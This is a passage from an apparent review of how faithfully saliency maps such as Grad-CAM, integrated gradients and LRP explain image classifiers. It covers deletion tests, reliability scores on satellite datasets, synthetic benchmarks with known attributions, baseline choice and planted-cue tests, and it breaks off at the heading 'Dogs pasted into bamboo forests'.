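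This is nearly the reverse of Hsu and Li's ranking, in which integrated gradients marked the expected region most often and Grad-CAM least often. In the 2021 paper, the proposed method did about as well as Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed, which suggests that Grad-CAM led because its maps are smooth rather than because they are more faithful to the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD.

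Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so a network can often make up for a missing pixel from the ones around it. Removing the pixels marked by a speckled map leaves many of their neighbours in place, while removing those marked by a smooth map of the same total area takes out a solid block and the information in it. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels.

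The holes can also carry information. If a map follows an oval crater exactly, removing its top pixels leaves an oval hole, and the new network can learn that oval holes mean "crater". A map could therefore do worse than random removal because it traces the rim so well. This may partly explain why the speckled, edge-following maps did so badly, though none of these results isolates this effect.

### Ten scores on three sets of satellite images

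Klotz and colleagues compared many scores on the same saliency maps, without retraining the models, and then tested the scores themselves. Their images come from three land-cover datasets, and one image can have several labels. BigEarthNet covers ten European countries, with 10-metre pixels, ten spectral bands and 19 classes. DeepGlobe has colour images of Thailand, Indonesia and India, with half-metre pixels and six classes. Five Billion Pixels covers parts of China, with 4-metre pixels, four bands and 24 classes.

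The researchers trained a ResNet on each dataset and made saliency maps with occlusion, LIME, Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the image with a reference image and passes the difference in output back through the layers. It is the closest of the five to integrated gradients, which they didn't test. They also included a sixth method that filled each map with random numbers.

The occlusion patch was always 50 pixels wide. It covered 17% of a BigEarthNet or DeepGlobe image but only 4% of a Five Billion Pixels image. On the ground, it spanned 500 metres in BigEarthNet and 25 metres in DeepGlobe. Comparisons of occlusion between the datasets therefore mix the effect of the images with the effect of patch size.

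The table lists the ten scores with their reliability, averaged over the three datasets.

| Score | What it measures | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Largest change in the map under slight noise | 0.79 |
| Average sensitivity | Average change in the map under slight noise | 0.68 |
| Weight randomisation | Rise in the map's entropy when the weights are random | 0.68 |
| Complexity | How evenly the map spreads its values | 0.63 |
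| IROF | Fall in the output as high-ranked segments disappear | 0.60 |
| Random logit | Similarity between the maps for two classes | 0.60 |
| Sparseness | Concentration of the values in a few pixels | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Correlation between removed attributions and the fall in output | 0.56 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Share of the object's mask that the highest values cover | 0.52 |
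| Top-K intersection | Share of the K highest-valued pixels inside the mask | 0.51 |

The reliability figures come from MetaQuantus, a program that adds noise to the image or to the network's weights and recalculates each score. A change counts as minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it doesn't. After a minor change, a reliable score should have a similar distribution over the images and rank the saliency methods in the same order. After a disruptive change, the distribution should be different and the original map should score better than the new one. MetaQuantus rates each of these four conditions from 0 to 1 and averages the ratings.

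A score that always returned the same number would perfectly meet both conditions for minor changes and fail both for disruptive ones, giving it a reliability of 0.50. The two localisation scores have reliabilities of 0.51 and 0.52, barely higher. Klotz and colleagues trace the problem to images filled by a single class, where top-K intersection is always 1. The pattern is clearest in the results for DeepGlobe, which has the fewest classes per image.

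A reliable score also doesn't necessarily measure faithfulness. The local Lipschitz estimate ranks first, but it measures only whether a map stays stable when the image barely changes, and a program that always coloured the centre red would be perfectly stable. Klotz and colleagues recommend the robustness and randomisation scores for their reliability but add that reliability doesn't imply validity. The two scores that come closest to measuring faithfulness, IROF and the faithfulness estimate, have reliabilities of only 0.60 and 0.56.

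### Fill value and order of removal

Klotz and colleagues tried to make IROF more reliable on BigEarthNet by changing its settings. Removing the most relevant segments first gave a reliability of 0.58 with a uniform random fill, 0.61 with black and 0.64 with the mean value. Removing the least relevant segments first and filling them with the mean gave 0.75.

The order of removal made more difference than the fill. Reversing the order with the mean fill added 0.11, while switching from black to the mean fill added only 0.03. The researchers didn't report a run that used a black fill and removed the least relevant segments first, so it isn't clear whether the two improvements are additive.

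They attribute the effect of order to redundancy. A class that covers most of an image has similar pixels everywhere, so removing the highest-ranked ones changes the output slowly. A class that covers a small area disappears almost at once. The usual order, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first, therefore makes maps of small classes look more faithful. On landforms, it would favour maps of isolated craters over maps of dune fields, even if the maps were equally good.

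Redundancy can also make the faithfulness estimate unreliable. If removing any small set of farmland pixels barely changes the output, the score becomes a correlation with a nearly constant quantity. Such a correlation is numerically unstable, so small chance variations can strongly affect it.

Klotz and colleagues drew a Grad-CAM map for farmland on one DeepGlobe image, then removed pixels in two orders. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, the farmland probability was 0.98 after 10% of the pixels had gone, 0.64 after half and 0.31 after 90%. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, it was still 0.72 after 90%. Both tests removed the same share of pixels, so the amount removed can't explain the gap between 0.31 and 0.72, though the shape of the removed area might explain some of it. The gap is still decent evidence that Grad-CAM ranked the pixels usefully on this image,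 and it is better evidence than either figure alone.

### What a random map scores

To help interpret the scores, the table gives the random map's result on each dataset, followed by the range for the five real methods. Higher values count as better for every score in the paper's tables.

| Score | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.39; real 0.61–0.73 | 0.44; real 0.53–0.75 | 0.37; real 0.65–0.81 |
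| IROF | 0.44; real 0.48–0.59 | 0.57; real 0.65–0.68 | 0.39; real 0.55–0.62 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.60; real 0.05–1.00 | 0.78; real 0.43–1.00 | 0.45; real 0.41–1.00 |
| Weight randomisation | 0.26; real 0.25–0.67 | 0.36; real 0.23–0.66 | 0.17; real 0.16–0.69 |
| Top-K intersection | 0.47; real 0.48–0.50 | 0.59; real 0.62–0.74 | 0.45; real 0.43–0.48 |
| Random logit | 0.96; real 0.23–0.81 | 0.97; real 0.22–0.83 | 0.98; real 0.29–0.73 |

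On BigEarthNet, Grad-CAM has a top-K intersection of 0.50, meaning that half of its highest values are in the right place. Random numbers score 0.47, so Grad-CAM covers only about 6% of the distance from the random score to a perfect one. On DeepGlobe, it scores 0.74 against 0.59 for random numbers, which is about 37% of the distance. On Five Billion Pixels, LRP does slightly worse than random numbers.

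The random score depends on the size of the mask. If a class covers 47% of an image, then on average 47% of randomly chosen pixels will lie inside the mask. Random numbers would score about 0.05 for a crater that covers 5% of an image and 0.90 for a dune field that covers 90%, so a localisation score should be more informative for the crater. Localisation scores for landforms are therefore hard to interpret without the random score for each class.

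Random logit fails in another way. It compares the map for the predicted class with the map for a different class, assuming that different outputs should have different explanations. Two sets of random numbers differ more than any two real maps, so random maps score best on all three datasets. Klotz and colleagues still consider the score useful for catching methods whose maps don't change with the output. However, it can give correct maps poor scores, since faithful maps for "ship" and "sea" may both mark the water.

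Average sensitivity has a similar weakness. Random maps beat every real method on DeepGlobe and Five Billion Pixels, with 0.84 and 0.85.

Although the two removal scores are only modestly reliable, every real method beats the random map on both scores in all three datasets, by 0.04 to 0.44. This is the most direct evidence in the study that the maps contain some information about what the networks used. It doesn't prove that the maps are faithful in detail, because a map can beat a random one by being roughly right about one large region.

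The removal scores don't produce a clear winner either. Averaged over the datasets, occlusion has the highest faithfulness estimate at 0.73, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.71. On IROF, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT tie for first at 0.61, while occlusion, LIME and LRP each score 0.58. Occlusion also has a built-in advantage on these tests because they work in much the same way as it does.

Klotz and colleagues nevertheless recommend Grad-CAM as a general starting point, because it has the highest average over all the scores and takes 0.12 seconds per map, compared with about 2 seconds for occlusion and nearly 29 for LIME. That average includes stability, compactness and overlap with masks as well as faithfulness, so a smooth, compact map with its highest values on the labelled class will score well whether or not the network used that area. Speed is a good reason to start with Grad-CAM, but its high average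 is weak evidence that its maps show what the network used.

Compactness is an especially doubtful sign of a good saliency map when the feature is widespread. Klotz and colleagues show two maps of an image almost filled by forest. Occlusion marked nearly all of it and got a sparseness score of 0.08, while LRP marked one small area and got 0.47, which counts as better. They call the LRP map misleading, but it may not be, since a network could recognise a forest from one distinctive patch. The compact map would score better on sparseness either way, so the score can't show whether the map is misleading.

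The area a class covers in an image also affects how its map looks. LRP divides a total roughly equal to the output among the pixels. On one image with similar outputs for farmland and urban land, pixels in the larger farmland area got values of up to 0.02, while those in the smaller urban area got up to 0.18. Integrated gradients also divides a fixed total, so a dune field will tend to have fainter pixels than a small crater even when both raise the output equally. Rescaling each map for display hides this difference and makes a few extreme pixels more prominent.

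### Checking the direction of the scores

Some of Klotz and colleagues' formulas don't match the arrows in their tables. Their formula for IROF is the same as $D$ above, the average share of the output that remains. A faithful map should make this share small, but the text and tables treat high values as good. Guo and colleagues subtract the remaining share from 1, which makes high values good. With their formula, the better map in the dune example would score 0.55 and the worse one 0.15. Klotz and colleagues' tables probably use this formula too, because the random map has the lowest IROF on all three datasets.

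The paper defines random logit as the SSIM between two maps, where lower is better, but the tables again have an upward arrow. Two independent random maps have an SSIM near zero, yet their scores in the tables are 0.96 to 0.98. These scores make sense only if the tables show something like 1 minus the SSIM.

The same applies to average sensitivity, the local Lipschitz estimate and complexity. The printed formula for complexity is the entropy of the map, which is close to its maximum for random numbers. But the tables give the random map scores of 0.00, 0.03 and 0.00, which fit the formula only if someone reversed and rescaled the scores before printing them. If so, the comparisons between methods still hold, but anyone who recomputes the scores from the printed formulas could rank the methods backwards.

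Direction may also affect IROF's measured reliability. In the BigEarthNet test with noise in the images, the original IROF score was better than the score after a disruptive change in only 1% of comparisons. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and unfamiliar images. But if IROF had failed to respond to the disruption, the original score should have been better roughly half the time. A reversed sign in the calculation could explain why it was almost always worse. If the sign was reversed, IROF is more reliable than the table suggests. Checking the sign and rerunning the test would show whether this happened.

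### One airplane or several volcanoes

Klotz and colleagues, citing a 2021 paper by Huang and co-workers, write that Grad-CAM marks only one of the five airplanes in a scene. Hsu and Li found that Grad-CAM marked several objects of the same type in 71% of the images that had them. One scene doesn't contradict that rate, but Klotz and colleagues attribute the failure to Grad-CAM's formula. If they are right, Hsu and Li's successes are surprising.

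Their derivation takes two objects that occupy equally large regions of a grid. The gradient is $\nabla_1$ over one region and $\nabla_2$ over the other, and each region covers $N$ of the grid's $Z$ cells. Grad-CAM then gives the whole grid the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{N}{Z}\left(\nabla_1+\nabla_2\right)$$

The larger gradient dominates this weight, and Grad-CAM multiplies both regions by it, so the map loses the difference between the two contributions. If the grid's values are equally high over both airplanes, the map marks both even when only one affects the score, just as it marked the unused gravel in the earlier two-cell example. The averaging error therefore tends to make the map mark too many objects, and it can't by itself explain a missing airplane.

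The premise also fits their own networks poorly. A ResNet normally has the pooled design, in which $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ are equal, so the problem they describe doesn't arise. It can arise in VGG16, which Hsu and Li used, but even there Grad-CAM usually marked several objects.

A Grad-CAM map could leave out an airplane for other reasons. The grid's values may be so much higher over one airplane that the others look blue after rescaling. Airplanes of different sizes may trigger different patterns, whose grids have different weights. Five small airplanes may also share a few cells of a coarse grid and merge into one blob, while volcanoes are usually larger and further apart. Any of these would reconcile the two findings. Size is probably the easiest to measure, since Hsu and Li's dataset has boxes. If size is the cause, Grad-CAM should fail mostly on the images with the smallest objects.

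### Earlier comparisons on satellite and climate data

Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos (2021), in *Evaluating explainable artificial intelligence methods for multi-label deep learning classification tasks*, compared ten saliency methods on BigEarthNet and SEN12MS, another set of satellite images, using both quantitative scores and inspection. They separately examined straightforward predictions, images where several labels compete, and images the network got wrong. Hsu and Li left this last case for later.

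The 2021 study found occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME the most interpretable and reliable. None of the three produces a fine-grained map, and occlusion and LIME need a lot of computation. Klotz and colleagues later agreed about Grad-CAM but not about LIME, which fell well behind when they averaged only the most reliable score from each category. They suggest that LIME struggles on land cover because hiding a few segments rarely changes the prediction, so the simple model it fits has almost nothing to learn from. They also divided each image into only 15 segments for LIME. According to Klotz and colleagues, the 2021 study used zero as its fill value, so the farmland problem could affect its occlusion maps too.

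Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, ran a similar comparison using simulated climate data. They used 40 simulated runs of the Earth's climate from 1920 to 2080, each with 161 maps of annual average temperature. They trained one dense network and one convolutional network to identify the decade of each map, then scored the saliency methods on the same five properties as Klotz and colleagues. They reported each result as a skill score, which measures how much a method improves on a random saliency map.

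For both networks, integrated gradients, LRP and the gradient multiplied by the input did well on faithfulness, robustness and complexity but less well on randomisation. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and two related methods were about as robust and did better on randomisation, but they did worse on faithfulness and complexity.

Two differences between the tests may explain why integrated gradients did well in Bommer and colleagues' study but failed in ROAR. Bommer and colleagues score the trained network itself, while ROAR scores a new one. They also standardised the temperature at every point on the map, so that zero means the average for that place over the training data. An all-zero reference therefore looks like an ordinary year, whereas in a photograph it would be a black image. Images of dunes and craters have no such natural zero, because the same pixel shows different ground in every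 image.

The trade-off between the two groups of methods may also come from how the scores are calculated. Most faithfulness scores measure how much the output changes when an input value is replaced with a fixed one. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input estimate the effect of nearly the same change. A plain gradient can give the exact effect of a tiny change and still score badly on a test that removes the whole value.

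## Evidence from invented data with a known answer

Deletion tests can show that a saliency map is better than random numbers, but nobody can calculate what a perfect map of a real satellite image would look like. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the data. They choose a rule that turns an image into an output, generate images and train a network to reproduce the rule. If the rule is simple enough, they can calculate how much each pixel contributed to the output and compare a saliency map with that answer. The weakness of this method is that it judges the map against the rule, even though the map is supposed to describe the network.

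### A rule for three cells

The simplest suitable rule is an additively separable function. It works out a contribution for each grid cell from that cell's value alone, then adds the contributions together:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_d(x_d)$$

In a simple example, three cells of sea each hold the difference between this month's temperature and the usual temperature for the season. The first cell contributes twice its value, and the second contributes minus its value. The third contributes three times its value up to a value of 1, and its contribution then falls by 1 for each unit above that. In a month when the values are −1, −1 and 2, the contributions are −2, 1 and 2, and the output is their sum, 1. These contributions are the true attribution relative to a reference of zero, which here means a month with the usual temperatures.

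| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −1 | −1 | 2 | |
| True contribution | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.97 |
| Gradient times value | −2 | 1 | −2 | 0.28 |
| Fall in output when the cell is set to zero | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The gradient has the wrong sign for every cell's contribution, although it correctly measures how the output would change if each cell warmed. Warming the first cell would raise the output, so its gradient is positive, but the cell is colder than usual and therefore lowers the output. In a warm month the two signs would agree.

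Occlusion and integrated gradients match the truth exactly because both formulas reduce to $C_i(x_i)$ for any additive rule in which a cell at zero contributes nothing. An additive benchmark therefore can't reveal the faults described earlier, such as saturation between two volcanoes or the lake detector that compares water with shore, because those faults arise only when pixels interact.

### A million invented temperature maps

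Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, applied this idea to maps of sea-surface temperature with 458 cells. They drew one million random maps using the correlations between real sea temperatures, so nearby cells tended to be warm or cold together. Each cell's contribution followed a line through zero with five bends and random slopes, and neighbouring cells had similar lines.

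The network had six dense hidden layers. It trained on 900,000 maps and explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in the output on the other 100,000. A linear regression explained 65%. The team wanted a nearly perfect network because, as they acknowledge, judging a saliency map by the contributions in the rule would otherwise be unfair.

The team measured the correlation between each saliency map and the true contributions. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad averaged almost zero. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion of one cell at a time and the basic version of LRP all averaged about 0.8. Another version of LRP, which passes back only positive contributions, did not distinguish positive from negative contributions. In one example it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output when the Atlantic had lowered it. Its correlation in that example was only 0.58 even when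 the team compared the map with the absolute values of the true contributions.

Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the four best methods capture the rule very closely. But integrated gradients and occlusion are exact for additive rules, so they would have scored almost exactly 1 if the network had learned the rule perfectly. They must therefore have scored lower mainly because the network learned the rule imperfectly.

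The linear regression results call for the same caution. For a linear model, gradient times input is exactly each cell's contribution relative to zero, so all of its maps were faithful to the model. They still averaged only about 0.55, because the model had not learned the rule. A reader who saw only that score might have blamed the saliency method.

### Accurate networks that learned a different rule

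When cells are correlated, a network can predict nearly perfectly even if its cells' contributions differ from the rule's. Suppose the first two cells in the example always have the same value. Together they contribute $2x - x = x$, so a network that uses only the first of them, with a weight of 1, makes the same predictions as the rule. The true contributions in this network for the example month are −1, 0 and 2. A faithful map of the network has a correlation of 0.89 with the rule's contributions, and any change that raised this correlation would make the map less faithful.

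*The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) tested this by strengthening the correlations in the 2021 benchmark step by step. The team trained several networks on each rule, using between 1,000 and one million samples. Stronger correlation could make the attributions vary dramatically. Correlated cells may lead networks to learn different rules and may also make saliency methods less faithful. The team found these two effects hard to separate, but their results suggest that the variation came mainly from networks learning very different patterns for the same task.

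Scoring blocks of neighbouring cells instead of single cells reduced the variation substantially. The three-cell example shows why this can work, since the first two contributions add up to −1 in both the rule and the network. Krell and colleagues also suggest comparing the maps of several retrained networks to detect the problem on real data, where there is no known answer. For a dune classifier, this would mean retraining it from different starting weights and checking whether the red areas stay in the same place.

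In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) checked a network against physical equations instead of an additive rule. They used Lorenz-63, a set of three equations whose solution circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Their network forecast the state a short time ahead with an $R^2$ of 0.9999. They calculated from the equations what three kinds of method would give for the real system: the gradient, the gradient times the input, and the gradient integrated from a reference.

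Each kind of method agreed best with the answer calculated for that kind. Excluding the positive-only version of LRP, attribution sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching answer and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. So a low score may only mean that the method was compared with the answer to a different question, as plain gradients were in the 2021 study.

More surprisingly, agreement with the equations was often worst where the network forecast best. Within a lobe, small errors don't grow quickly, so a network can forecast well even if it relies on the wrong variable. Near the crossing between lobes, forecasts were worse but the attributions were closer to the equations. The same might be true of easy landform images. If almost any rule would label an isolated crater correctly, a correct label is little evidence of which rule the network learned.

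### Circular and square frames

Dense networks are rarely used for satellite images, so Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) tested convolutional networks in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. They generated 65-by-65-pixel images containing circular and square frames of random number, size and position, and trained a network to decide which shape covered more pixels in total. After training on 450,000 images, the network classified just over 99% of 50,000 test images correctly.

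For the class "squares cover more", each pixel of a square frame counts as +1, each pixel of a circular frame as −1 and every other pixel as 0. The table compares the correlations with those from the 2021 study. Except where noted, the 2021 figures are averages over the test set. The 2022 figures are typical values for the example images.

| Method | Temperature maps, dense network | Frames, convolutional network |
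|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Occlusion of one cell | 0.8 | Not tested |
| LRP, basic rule | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.58 (one example, signs ignored) | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, combination of both rules | Not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| Deep SHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP) | Not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | Not tested | 0.4 |

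The positive-only version of LRP found the frames but did worst because it gave them all the same sign. In one image, the squares covered 270 pixels and the circle 180. A map that marked all 450 pixels equally and nothing else would have a correlation of 0.19 with the truth. In another image, with 342 circle pixels and 255 square pixels, the correlation would be 0.14. The lost signs can therefore account for the entire low score. On a landform image, such a map might highlight a lake as evidence for "crater" when the lake had counted against it, and the map would still look sensible.

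PatternAttribution is designed to separate the useful signal in an image from distracting variation. This method also got some signs wrong, giving positive values to some frames that had counted against the predicted class.

The second fault is gradient shattering, in which gradients vary almost like noise from one pixel to the next. It worsens in deeper networks. Mamalakis and colleagues blame it for part of the speckle in integrated gradients and gradient times input. The combined LRP rule avoids most of the speckle by using the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, and keeps the signs by using the basic rule in the dense layers.

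Some of its lead may come from how the team defined the truth. They gave every pixel of a frame the same value, which favours smooth maps. But the rule is not additive in the earlier sense, because whether a pixel counts as +1 or −1 depends on the shape its neighbours form. A network might tell squares from circles mainly by their corners, in which case a faithful map would be brightest there and score lower on the benchmark.

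The third fault is that some methods assign no importance to inputs equal to zero. The team subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that frame pixels had a value of 0 and the others −1, and adjusted the network's first layer to keep all its predictions the same. As in the black-lake problem, gradient times input, integrated gradients with an all-zero reference and most versions of LRP then assigned no importance to the body of each frame and mostly marked its edge.

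Integrated gradients went wrong because the team left its reference at zero instead of shifting it along with the image. They did shift the reference when they calculated the correct answer, using an image of −1 everywhere. With that reference, integrated gradients would return exactly its original map, because neither the gradients nor the distances from the reference would change.

### Counting atmospheric rivers

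The same study includes a task without a known answer. The network classified simulated weather maps as containing none, one, or two or more atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of water vapour. Each sample consisted of two wind maps and one moisture map. The network was trained on 2,370 samples and classified 62% of 366 test samples correctly. Experts had outlined the rivers, but Mamalakis and colleagues rightly did not treat the outlines as the true attribution, because the network could have used information from outside them.

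This network was almost twice as deep as the one for the frames, and its maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients and basic LRP were too noisy to interpret. The combined LRP rule and Deep SHAP highlighted wind patterns near the two rivers in the example. The team concluded that the network had used those patterns, but this again is a judgement of plausibility. It may well be correct for this example, but a network that is wrong on 38% of test samples can't be using the rivers reliably.

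Deep SHAP's good performance is also hard to predict from the frames, where it was about as noisy as integrated gradients. The study's summary lists it as sensitive to gradient shattering. If the order of the methods can change between two tasks in one paper, their ranking on frames is weak evidence of how they would rank on craters.

### Choosing a reference

The trouble with zero inputs led the same three researchers to study references directly. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, they point out, even the obvious attribution $w_i x_i$ assumes a reference of zero. With a reference $\hat x$, the attribution is

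$$w_i\,(x_i - \hat x_i)$$

so the attribution depends on the reference, as it did for the lake detector.

In *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff demonstrate this with 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. They trained a small dense network to take one year's temperature map and estimate the average global temperature across all the simulations. Its average error on test data was about 0.07°C. They then explained one estimate, 15.4°C for a simulated 2022, using four references.

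| Reference | Network's output for it | Total to divide among the cells | Areas highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia and North America |

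The first map shows why the network's estimate differed from 0°C, which few climate scientists would ask. The second shows which regions made 2022 warmer than the late nineteenth century. The Himalayas matter a great deal in the second map but little in the first. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference, so here the choice of reference mattered far more than the choice between the two methods.

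The experiment shows that methods can disagree solely because they use different references. It doesn't show that any of the four maps is faithful, because the simulated climate has no known attribution.

For classification, the researchers recommend a single reference that contains no information and makes every class equally likely. Running Hsu and Li's network on a black image would show whether black meets this condition. Even if black did, the saliency map of a lake with black water would still leave out the water.

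### Shapes on busy backgrounds

Landforms rarely appear against a blank background. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, put T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on three kinds of background: random noise, noise smoothed so that nearby pixels resemble each other, and grey photographs. They tested 16 saliency methods on three kinds of model and compared the maps' scores with those of random maps, two edge detectors and the image itself. Popular methods often did not significantly outperform the random maps and edge detectors. Maps for the same task could also differ vastly between kinds of model.

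Part of their explanation is that a model can use background pixels to remove noise, much as the least-squares model could in Hooker and colleagues' toy example. Statisticians call such a pixel a suppressor variable. Clark and colleagues treat any importance given to a suppressor as an error, because a suppressor on its own has no statistical link to the label. *EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform that draws on the same images, also reports that suppressors lower the scores.

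Yet the model does use the suppressor, and changing that pixel changes the output, so a faithful map has to mark it. The low scores therefore mix maps that are wrong about the model with maps that correctly show the model using the background, and this benchmark can't separate them. The researchers do allow for the opposite case, where a model needs only part of the block. One of their scores is the share of all the attribution that falls on the block, which doesn't penalise a map for leaving out part of the block.

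In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues published a benchmark designed to challenge coarse saliency maps. Its images show shapes from six classes (circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty) on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, angle, size and position, and some are very small. Every class has the same range of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds don't appear in training. The networks classified about 99% of test images correctly, so the team assumes they used the shapes.

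The score is the cosine similarity between the saliency map and a mask of the shape, which is 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a shape fills a square of 8 by 8 pixels and the map marks one cell of 32 by 32 pixels around it. The similarity is

$$\frac{64}{\sqrt{64}\,\sqrt{1024}} = 0.25$$

although the map is red in the right place. A last-layer Grad-CAM map could hardly do better on such a small shape.

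Domeniconi and colleagues used the shapes to find out which scores can be trusted on real photographs, not to rank CAM methods. They made maps on four networks with five CAM-style methods and five others, including integrated gradients, and checked which scores rose and fell with the map's similarity to the mask. The best was their own score, ARCC, which combines a deletion test (ROAD) with measures of compactness and self-consistency. The worst was Average Drop, a popular score that keeps the highlighted pixels, dims the rest and records how far the class probability falls. A nearly uniform grey map could do about as well on Average Drop as a real map.

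They then used ARCC to compare CAM methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with and without their refinement, RefineCAM. RefineCAM multiplies a detailed map from an early layer by maps from deeper layers. The figures are for the early-layer maps.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
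| ScoreCAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

The refinement raised 13 of the 20 scores and lowered the other seven. Integrated gradients scored between 0.17 and 0.44. Some of the improvement may come from how ARCC is calculated, because multiplying maps whose values lie between 0 and 1 tends to shrink the highlighted area, which improves the ARCC score.

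This preference works against widespread features, as the sparseness score did with the forest. Suppose a map gets full marks for deletion and self-consistency. If it correctly marks a crater covering 5% of the image, its ARCC is 0.98. If it correctly marks a dune field covering 90%, its ARCC is

$$\frac{3}{1 + \frac{1}{0.1} + 1} = 0.25$$

so ARCC would need testing on widespread features before anyone used it to choose a method for dunes.

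An empty circle differs from a filled one only in the hole, where the background shows through. The team says that including any background in a saliency map is definitely an error. If the mask covers only the drawn ring, a map that marks the hole will therefore lose points for highlighting the pixels that separate the two classes. Similarly, if a lake detector compares water with shore, a mask of only the water would penalize a map for marking the shore.

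### From invented scenes to landforms

Failures on invented data are more likely than successes to recur on real images. Integrated gradients gives zero to any pixel that equals its reference, whether the image is invented or real. The correlation of 0.8 on temperature maps is not guaranteed to hold on real images, and it dropped to between 0.5 and 0.6 on the frames.

Hsu and Li's methods have also been only partly tested. Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 study included Grad-CAM. The 2021 study hid one cell at a time, while an occlusion patch on a photograph hides hundreds of pixels at once. Domeniconi and colleagues tested methods related to Grad-CAM on early layers.

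A landform classifier also wouldn't meet the condition that makes these benchmarks fair. The frames network had 450,000 training images and was right more than 99% of the time. Hsu and Li had about 578 training images, and their network was right on 88% of the test set. Even very high accuracy isn't enough, as the correlated cells and the Lorenz forecasts show. With an invented rule, researchers can at least change one cell or a group of cells and compare the change in the network's output with the change in the rule's. If the two differ, the known answer describes the rule but not the network, and a map shouldn't be marked down for departing from it.

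Invented scenes leave out much of what makes satellite images difficult. Domeniconi and colleagues concede that their shapes lack the variety and texture of natural scenes. Satellite images also have several spectral bands that often carry much the same information. If red and near-infrared vary together over sand, a network can use either band, just as it can use either of the first two cells in the example, and retraining may shift the attribution from one band to the other. The images of frames and of T and L blocks had a single band, so they couldn't be used to test for this shift.

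The largest difference is context. Domeniconi and colleagues gave every class the same backgrounds so that they could be sure what the right answer was. Real dunes come with a particular kind of gravel, and the most important question in the dune example is whether a map would reveal a network's reliance on that gravel. Tests on the invented data can't show this because the backgrounds carry no information about the label.

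## Evidence from planted false cues and from people who use the maps

Researchers plant false cues in real images to test whether a saliency map would reveal that a network relies on the background of images. They add something like a watermark to the training images of one class, confirm that the trained network uses it, and then check whether a saliency map marks it.

In these tests, saliency maps often highlight a compact, visible cue such as a text tag. They are much worse at revealing cues that cover large areas, such as blur. Some maps also highlight a tag that the network ignores, so the highlighting is not proof that the network uses the tag.

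### Proving that the network uses the cue

Suppose someone stamps a small white square in the corner of every dune image and trains a network on the result. The network may learn the square, but it could also use the dunes, which still predict the label. If the square is blank on the saliency map, the map may therefore be right, so the test needs separate evidence of what the network uses.

The simplest evidence comes from adding the square to images of other classes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this into a number called the spurious score. If $f(x)$ is the label the network gives image $x$, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the cue added, and $j$ is the class that had the cue in training, the score is

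$$\Pr\big[f(x^{+}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big]$$

If the network labels 100 images as craters, lakes or volcanoes, and 90 of them switch to "dunes" when the square is added, the score is 0.9. The researchers count a network as relying on a cue if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every class and every cue they tested. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends this kind of direct evaluation for questions about spurious features.

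A high score shows that the cue is enough to produce the label. The network may still use the dunes when both are present, so a faithful map might mark the square, the dunes or both.

The score also works only for a cue that somebody has thought of. Anyone who suspects that the square affects the model can measure that effect without a saliency map. People draw the maps mainly to find cues that nobody suspects, and how well the maps do this is harder to test.

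### Dogs pasted into bamboo forests

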